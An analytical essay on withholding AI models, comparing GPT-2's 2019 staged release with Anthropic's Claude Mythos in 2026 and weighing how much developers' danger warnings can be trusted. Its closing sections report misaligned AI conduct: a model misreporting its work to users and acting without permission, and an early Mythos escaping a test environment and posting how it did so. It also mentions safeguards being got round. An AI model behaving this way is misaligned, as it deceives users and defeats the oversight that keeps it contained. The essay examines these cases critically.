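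Several developers followed OpenAI's example. In May 2019 Hugging Face published a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 but decided not to release its large model. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover at first, but gave some researchers early access. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and justified the release by pointing out that the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were the same size. This justification is good evidence that OpenAI influenced other companies.

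But such restraint works only if everyone joins in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several groups can act alone, the group that is least worried decides for all of them. If *n* groups can publish a model and each independently has a probability *q* of doing so, the chance that it stays private is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each group able to build the model had a 20% chance of releasing it, the model would stay private 64% of the time with two such groups, 26% with six and about 1% with twenty. OpenAI knew of at least six by August. Grover also shows how partial restraint can fail, because the students built their full-size copy from code that its developers had made public.

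### Whether withholding provoked the replications

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that people saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to correct it. He thought fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. He gave CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples.

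OpenGPT-2 fits this explanation best. Its creators announced it with the words "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", and Brown University later called their work a "small act of rebellion". Grover fits less well. In their paper, Zellers and colleagues thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation and said they built Grover because existing large models gave users too little control over the text. Zellers did tell Shevlane that his group had asked for GPT-2 and could not get the weights, so withholding may have contributed. But neither account suggests that they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Salesforce also wanted a model users could control, and Nvidia wanted to train larger ones, so both would probably have gone ahead anyway.

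Clark is almost certainly right that a full release in February would have led to fewer replications, since few people would have needed one. But it would also have given everyone the full model six months earlier. Replications can shorten a delay, but they leave the public worse off than an immediate release only if the copies are more dangerous than the original. That is a reasonable worry about Grover and CTRL, because both were easier to direct than GPT-2.

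OpenAI could instead have kept quiet about GPT-2 altogether. Rivals would have had no paper to follow and no claim to disprove, so they might have taken longer to reproduce the model's abilities. But the public would have had no warning, and nobody outside OpenAI could have questioned the decision to withhold the model.

### The falling price of a copy

Clark also argued that secrecy was bound to fail because nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $50,000, and by his rough calculation it would cost $250 in 2024.

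Willison (2026) quotes a more recent comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU processors for 168 hours, at $8 an hour for each:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that slightly beat GPT-2's average score across 22 tests. It took about three hours and cost $73. By March, contributors to his project had cut the time to about two hours. (The figure of around $20 from 2024 was for the smallest version of GPT-2.)

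Programmers have made even faster progress on the smallest version. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public competition to train a model to the same performance in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR cautioned that improvements at this size may not carry over to models with 100 billion parameters or more.

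By Karpathy's figures, the price of training GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the number of years before someone with a budget of *B* dollars could afford to train it is

log(43,000 / B) / log(2.5)

A person with $5,000 would have had to wait about 2.3 years from 2019, and a person with $500 about 4.9 years. The price of training would have dropped by only half during OpenAI's nine-month delay. Clark's argument is therefore strong against keeping such a model secret permanently, but weak against a short delay. OpenAI's monopoly ended in August 2019 because two students had free use of $50,000 worth of computing and decided to publish, not because training had become cheaper.

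### The precedent

Some people thought the staged release mattered mainly as an example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that it had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for future projects. Etzioni, whose institute had staged Grover's release, took a similar view, though he questioned the fanfare. Clark said AI developers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

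OpenAI also took the question of publication norms to the Partnership on AI. The two organisations hosted a discussion in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. Companies could use the project's ideas without becoming more secretive. Salesforce, for example, tried out a review process based on them and then published CTRL. In 2021 the Partnership issued voluntary recommendations that researchers consider harmful consequences early in a project and that conferences take them into account when reviewing papers.

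OpenAI soon abandoned staged release for its best models. It sold access to GPT-3 through an API, partly to help pay for its research. The main difficulty of the GPT-2 decision had been that OpenAI could not take back published weights, and the API removed it by letting OpenAI cut off customers. But outsiders could no longer inspect or freely alter the model, and they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how people misused it.

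GPT-3's abilities also stayed out of public reach for longer than GPT-2's. Despite his restraint in 2019, Leahy helped found EleutherAI in 2020, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent. The group published useful smaller models, but people could not freely download a model of GPT-3's full size until July 2022, two years after the API opened, when an international group of researchers released BLOOM.

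In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, releasing both sizes on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release the month before to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not recall the weights once they were out.

For these tests, OpenAI's researchers acted as a skilled attacker might, fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other developers' open models and with o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of the open models that people could already download.

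OpenAI had published no comparable test before it withheld GPT-2. EFF complained about this in 2019, and Clark expressed regret about it in 2024. The choice of subjects also shows how far OpenAI's concerns had moved. Its main worry about GPT-2 had been propaganda, but a few months before releasing gpt-oss, it removed persuasion from the severe risks that its safety framework tracks.

### When a delay protects anyone

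Delaying a model's release protects people only while few other groups can build a similar model and those groups also withhold theirs. This was much more true of GPT-3 than of GPT-2, mainly because GPT-3 cost far more to train. A developer can't judge how long a delay will last without knowing what its rivals are doing, so Solaiman and colleagues urged laboratories to find ways of telling one another about unpublished work.

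Defenders also need something useful to do during a delay. Software makers can use the time to repair flaws, which is why Anthropic gave software defenders early access to Claude Mythos in 2026. Websites had no such flaws to repair in 2019. OpenAI released its best detector on the same day as the full GPT-2, so nobody could have installed it in advance. Social networks could improve their checks on accounts and posting patterns whether or not OpenAI delayed the release.

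The work done during the delay must then reduce the harm. An earlier detector would have done little by itself, because at 95% accuracy it would have flagged far more genuine posts than synthetic ones. OpenAI also hoped the delay would give the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read. But in Kreps and McCain's October test, eight months after the announcement, none of the readers suggested that a machine had written their story.

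## What one false alarm says about developers' later warnings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It said AI could now find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations so that they could fix important software first. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse, to everyone.

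Commentators immediately thought of GPT-2. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI did in 2019.

After the June release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, cited GPT-2 as a precedent against Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and he accused them of repeating the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning and that the world had not ended.

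Others thought Anthropic had a much better case than OpenAI. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* observed that GPT-2 had produced "passable text at best", whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in real software that people had missed for decades. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution was warranted this time.

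Marcus had been milder in April. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos*, he credited the company with "admirable restraint", though he bet that the danger was smaller than it sounded. He also quoted a friend who thought outsiders could not tell real concern from marketing and therefore wanted government oversight.

The "same play" that Marcus described in June consists of two cases seven years apart. A developer that used fear to sell its models would presumably do so more often, but OpenAI and Anthropic released many models in between without first declaring them unfit for the public. The June release was also consistent with the April announcement, in which Anthropic said it would make such models widely available once it had developed safeguards. The two quiet months prove little, because almost nobody outside the programme had the model.

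Marcus has a stronger point about the speed of the release. On 22 May, in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos. It released Fable about three weeks later. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic called its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

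Somebody apparently got round them within days. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that the US government then barred foreign nationals from using the new models, and that Anthropic had to switch them off for all customers to comply. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

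### How well the Mythos warning held up

Anthropic published far more evidence in April than OpenAI had in February 2019, but Heidy Khlaaf, an AI and cybersecurity expert whose comments Marcus recommended, complained that it gave no false-positive rate, meaning here the share of reported vulnerabilities that are not real. The security blog flyingpenguin made the same complaint in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, adding that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card did not count the vulnerabilities at all. Without a false-positive rate, a count of "thousands" means little, because a program that flagged every line of code would also catch every flaw in it.

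Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. The sample size matters less than how Anthropic picked the cases and who reviewed them, because 198 cases picked at random are enough to estimate the share of real flaws to within about 7 percentage points.

Anthropic supplied a rate in its May update. Mythos had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be both real and severe. At that rate the full set would contain

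0.624 × 6,202 ≈ 3,900 severe vulnerabilities

The claim of "thousands" therefore survived, by Anthropic's count, although more than a third of the model's severe ratings did not.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, audited Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 2,736 entries. Programmers had fixed 202 of them, while Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. Because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, Garrity doubted Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of its findings were real.

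Garrity's doubt depends on which entries are counted. Withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 9% of the whole ledger, which would fit Anthropic's rate, but 55% of the entries that have reached an outcome. The 9% is too low if Anthropic later withdraws some of the pending entries. The 55% is probably too high, since withdrawing a report takes less work than repairing software. Garrity's evidence on severity is clearer. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

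The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

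The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this was like scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. A newer version did better a month later, finishing the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

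These results count against the suggestion by the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype*, that Mythos might be little more than Anthropic's previous model tuned for a handful of benchmarks. They count less against the security expert Bruce Schneier's view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, because he denied only that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and the institute's network simulations tested whole attacks. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws.

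There is much less evidence about actual damage. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) covers 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. CyberScoop cautioned in *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) that it was too soon to assume this would continue, because Project Glasswing began only in April.

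The 1.3% figure shows that flaws found with AI are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws, but Anthropic had warned about what attackers would do if they had the model themselves. Recorded Future (2026) addresses that warning more directly, finding that most AI-enabled attacks in the same six months extended existing methods and were not fully autonomous. Yet attackers had no general access to Mythos for most of that time, so this finding doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have released the model in April.

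### How much one false alarm proves

A careful developer that acts on small risks will raise many false alarms. In the earlier break-even example, withholding a model was worthwhile at a 5% chance of serious misuse. If a developer rightly withholds models at that level of risk, 95% of its alarms will be false.

Compare it with a careless developer, whose alarms have nothing behind them and always come to nothing. By Bayes' rule, after *n* false alarms in a row,

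odds that the developer is careful = odds before × 0.95ⁿ

An observer who begins with even odds should go from 50% to 49% after one false alarm. GPT-2 was one false alarm.

A longer run of false alarms is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how high the risk must be before the careful developer issues a warning. The table gives the probability that the developer is careful, again starting from 50%.

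| False alarms in a row | Careful developer warns at a 5% risk | At a 20% risk | At a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| 5 | 44% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 26% | 1% | Almost zero |

Five false alarms would nearly prove that a developer had overestimated the risk if it put the chance of harm at one half each time, but would be very weak evidence if it put the chance at one in twenty. A developer that states no probability can claim after each false alarm that it meant the lower figure. OpenAI gave no probability in 2019, and Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the fallout "could be severe" did not give one either.

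The calculation treats each alarm as an independent test, which may favor the critics too much, because a precaution that works makes the alarm look false. If withholding a model prevents half of the disasters that would otherwise follow, 97.5% of the careful developer's alarms will be followed by no disaster, instead of 95%. OpenAI cannot use this excuse for GPT-2, since it published the full model after nine months and no wave of misuse followed. Anthropic may be better able to use it, because its partners spent the delay repairing software.

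The 2019 alarm was also OpenAI's, not Anthropic's. Three people worked on both, so the alarm is some evidence about Anthropic's judgement, but weaker than a false alarm by Anthropic would be.

A developer may also be sincere but bad at estimating risk, putting the chance of harm at 50% when it is really 5%. Listeners should discount such a developer's warnings as heavily as a dishonest developer's. Someone deciding whether to act on a warning mainly needs to know how often such warnings are right, though much of the argument over GPT-2 was about whether OpenAI meant what it said.

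### When a warning is good for business

Marcus made the argument about motives by quoting the investor Charlie Munger: "show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." Martin similarly said that organisations in general rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggested that frightening stories may be the best advertising an AI company can get, because they leave the public in awe of what its models can do.

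Incentives matter because they affect how often a developer warns about models that are harmless. Suppose that 5% of new models are gravely dangerous and that a developer warns about 90% of those. If it also warns about 10% of the harmless ones, the chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning, is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

If the prospect of publicity leads it to warn about 60% of the harmless ones, the chance falls to

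(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

The incentive makes the warning much less informative. A listener who knows about the incentive will end up with an estimate close to the 5% that applied before the warning.

Newport went further and argued that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim. In this example, discounting the warning completely returns the probability to 5%, which was enough to justify a delay in the earlier calculation. An empty warning is not evidence that a model is safe, so a listener who distrusts the developer has to look for other evidence about the model.

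The problem remains even if the developer is sincere. Stratechery, a business newsletter, sympathised with the cynics but thought Anthropic's cautious introduction of Mythos was justified and that the company believes what it says about safety. It still called it a "most beautiful coincidence" that every policy Anthropic adopts for safety's sake also suits its business. At Fable's launch, for example, Anthropic, citing safety, said the model would give worse help to anyone building a competing language model, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that after researchers and developers protested, Anthropic agreed to tell users whenever this happened.

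Others besides developers can gain from a warning. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security vendors and companies' own security chiefs have good reason to stress the worst case, even when they privately expect a fraction of it. He said many of his colleagues regarded Mythos as "pretty much what was expected". If a developer's warning spreads through an industry that sells protection, the number of people repeating it is weak evidence that it is true.

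### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

People may not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a developer that raises a false alarm could lose more trust than it should. Researchers have studied this possibility, often called the "cry wolf" effect, most closely in weather warnings. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, though they did not perceive their warnings as less accurate.

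But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report an experiment in which they controlled the false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a program that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms made them only modestly less willing to follow the advice, and a small reduction did not help. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions.

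This research suggests that a single false alarm seldom does lasting damage. But AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Residents of a town hear many tornado warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right. Developers have seldom withheld a model as too dangerous, and people still disagree about whether the GPT-2 warning was right seven years later. With so few cases, each may be easier to remember. A reader commenting on Marcus's April essay asked whether anyone remembered "OpenAI saying something similar about GPT2".

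The experiment on road salting has the more practical lesson. A developer that says "we think there is a 5% chance of serious harm" prepares its audience for the likely outcome, in which no serious harm occurs, unlike one whose warning reaches the public as "too dangerous to release".

### What an outsider can check

A developer's record and motives are weak evidence of whether its warning is right, so the details of each warning matter more. An outsider can compare the two announcements without guessing what anybody believed.

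| Question | GPT-2 in 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the developer demonstrated the harmful ability? | Partly: it published samples, but no test of whether they deceived anyone | Yes: it reported flaws in real software and working attacks |
| Did it name a route to damage? | Four kinds of misuse, with little on how the text would reach or affect people | Yes: attackers use a flaw before anyone repairs it |
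| Did outsiders verify the ability? | Months later, on readers who were mostly paid | Within weeks, on simulated networks without defenders |
| Could defenders use the delay? | Hardly | Yes, though they repaired flaws far more slowly than the model found them |
| Did the delay cost the developer anything? | Little revenue, since it had nothing to sell | Part of its lead, by its own account |

Mythos does better than GPT-2 on every question, but some of the answers are less certain than others. Critics argued about GPT-2 that a shortage of text was not what held propagandists back, and a similar argument applies to how Mythos would lead to damage. VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. If attackers already ignore most known flaws, a shortage of flaws is probably not what holds them back.

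The comparison is imperfect because an unpublished flaw has no repair, which makes it worth more to an attacker. Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests on known flaws in a web browser, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Swire said one risk after Mythos was that people would find it easier to turn a known flaw into an attack. GPT-2 had done nothing comparable for a propagandist, who would still have needed accounts and an audience.

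Defenders could use the delay to fix flaws, but open-source maintainers struggled to keep up. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 severe flaws in open-source software, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Companies that owned the code moved faster. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. A delay of a few months therefore protected well-staffed companies more than the volunteers whose software many of those companies use.

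A developer is less likely to raise an alarm over a harmless model if doing so would lose it money. In the example above, this would lower the 60% towards 10% and make each warning more informative. Amodei has argued that Anthropic accepted such a loss. In a post reported by Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, he said the company first had Mythos-class models in February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by waiting until June.

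That is plausible, but only Anthropic knows how large the lead was. The company still planned to earn some revenue by charging its partners for Mythos once they had used up to $100 million in free credits, and it gained a great deal of attention. An outsider can't easily tell whether the warning hurt Anthropic overall. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so any protection from withholding such a model would have been temporary.

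The same questions help in judging warnings from inside a company. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employers could safely release their most capable models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources (Parekh, 2026, *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*). These employees know the models far better than outsiders do, and they were not launching a product. But their employers have not released the models, so outsiders have little evidence to check the fears against. Such reports are a good reason to demand tests, but a much weaker basis for judging how dangerous the models are.

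### Warnings about abilities and conduct

OpenAI was roughly right about what GPT-2 could write but, as Clark later admitted, wrong about how soon people would misuse such models and how much harm that would do. The episode therefore gives little reason to distrust developers when they report what a model can do in a test.

The GPT-2 false alarm bears on claims about what strangers will do with a model's abilities. The Mythos warning covered both what the model could do and how people might misuse it. The AI Security Institute could confirm that the model carried out simulated attacks, but no test could show how many criminals would use it, how soon, or against whom. Someone who remembers GPT-2 should accept the institute's evidence about the model's abilities and stay cautious about predictions of misuse.

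A warning about a model's own conduct requires less of this guesswork. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

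Customers could suffer from these faults while using the model as intended, so OpenAI did not have to predict how propagandists or thieves would behave. It could also measure the faults by giving the model many tasks. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model gives a false account of its actions in 20. The rate is 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, the developer can expect false accounts in about 1,100 to 2,900 of them. OpenAI could not have made such a calculation about misuse of GPT-2 in February 2019.

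The motive is also different, because calling a model too powerful to release makes it sound impressive, while few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. Pearl concluded that Astra was simply a faulty product and credited OpenAI with not shipping it. Marcus's sequence of scare, hype and release doesn't fit this case, because OpenAI cancelled the release. OpenAI may still have gained a reputation for caution, and outsiders could not test the model to see how bad its faults were.

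Reports of a model's behaviour can also mislead if they leave out what the testers did. Quanta Magazine describes a widely repeated story about GPT-4's behaviour in a test, which OpenAI told in the model's system card without mentioning the testers' prompts and interventions. A model that does something alarming on its own initiative is very different from one that people steered towards it, and readers need the full instructions and a record of the testers' actions to tell which happened.

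The test must also resemble ordinary use. After its models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic simulated one of the incidents. Two newer models misbehaved substantially less often than the original model, but still at "concerning rates". Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The simulation can't confirm that forecast, but Anthropic can compare it with what its models do for customers.

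A model can also misbehave while someone is misusing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to ask what Mythos might do when given a difficult goal and imperfect restrictions, as well as what criminals might ask of it. During internal use, an early version of the model had escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so. Anthropic reported that the later version misbehaved less often than any of its predecessors, but that each lapse could be more serious because the model was more capable. GPT-2 offers no precedent for judging that claim, because it could only produce text and couldn't act on what it wrote.
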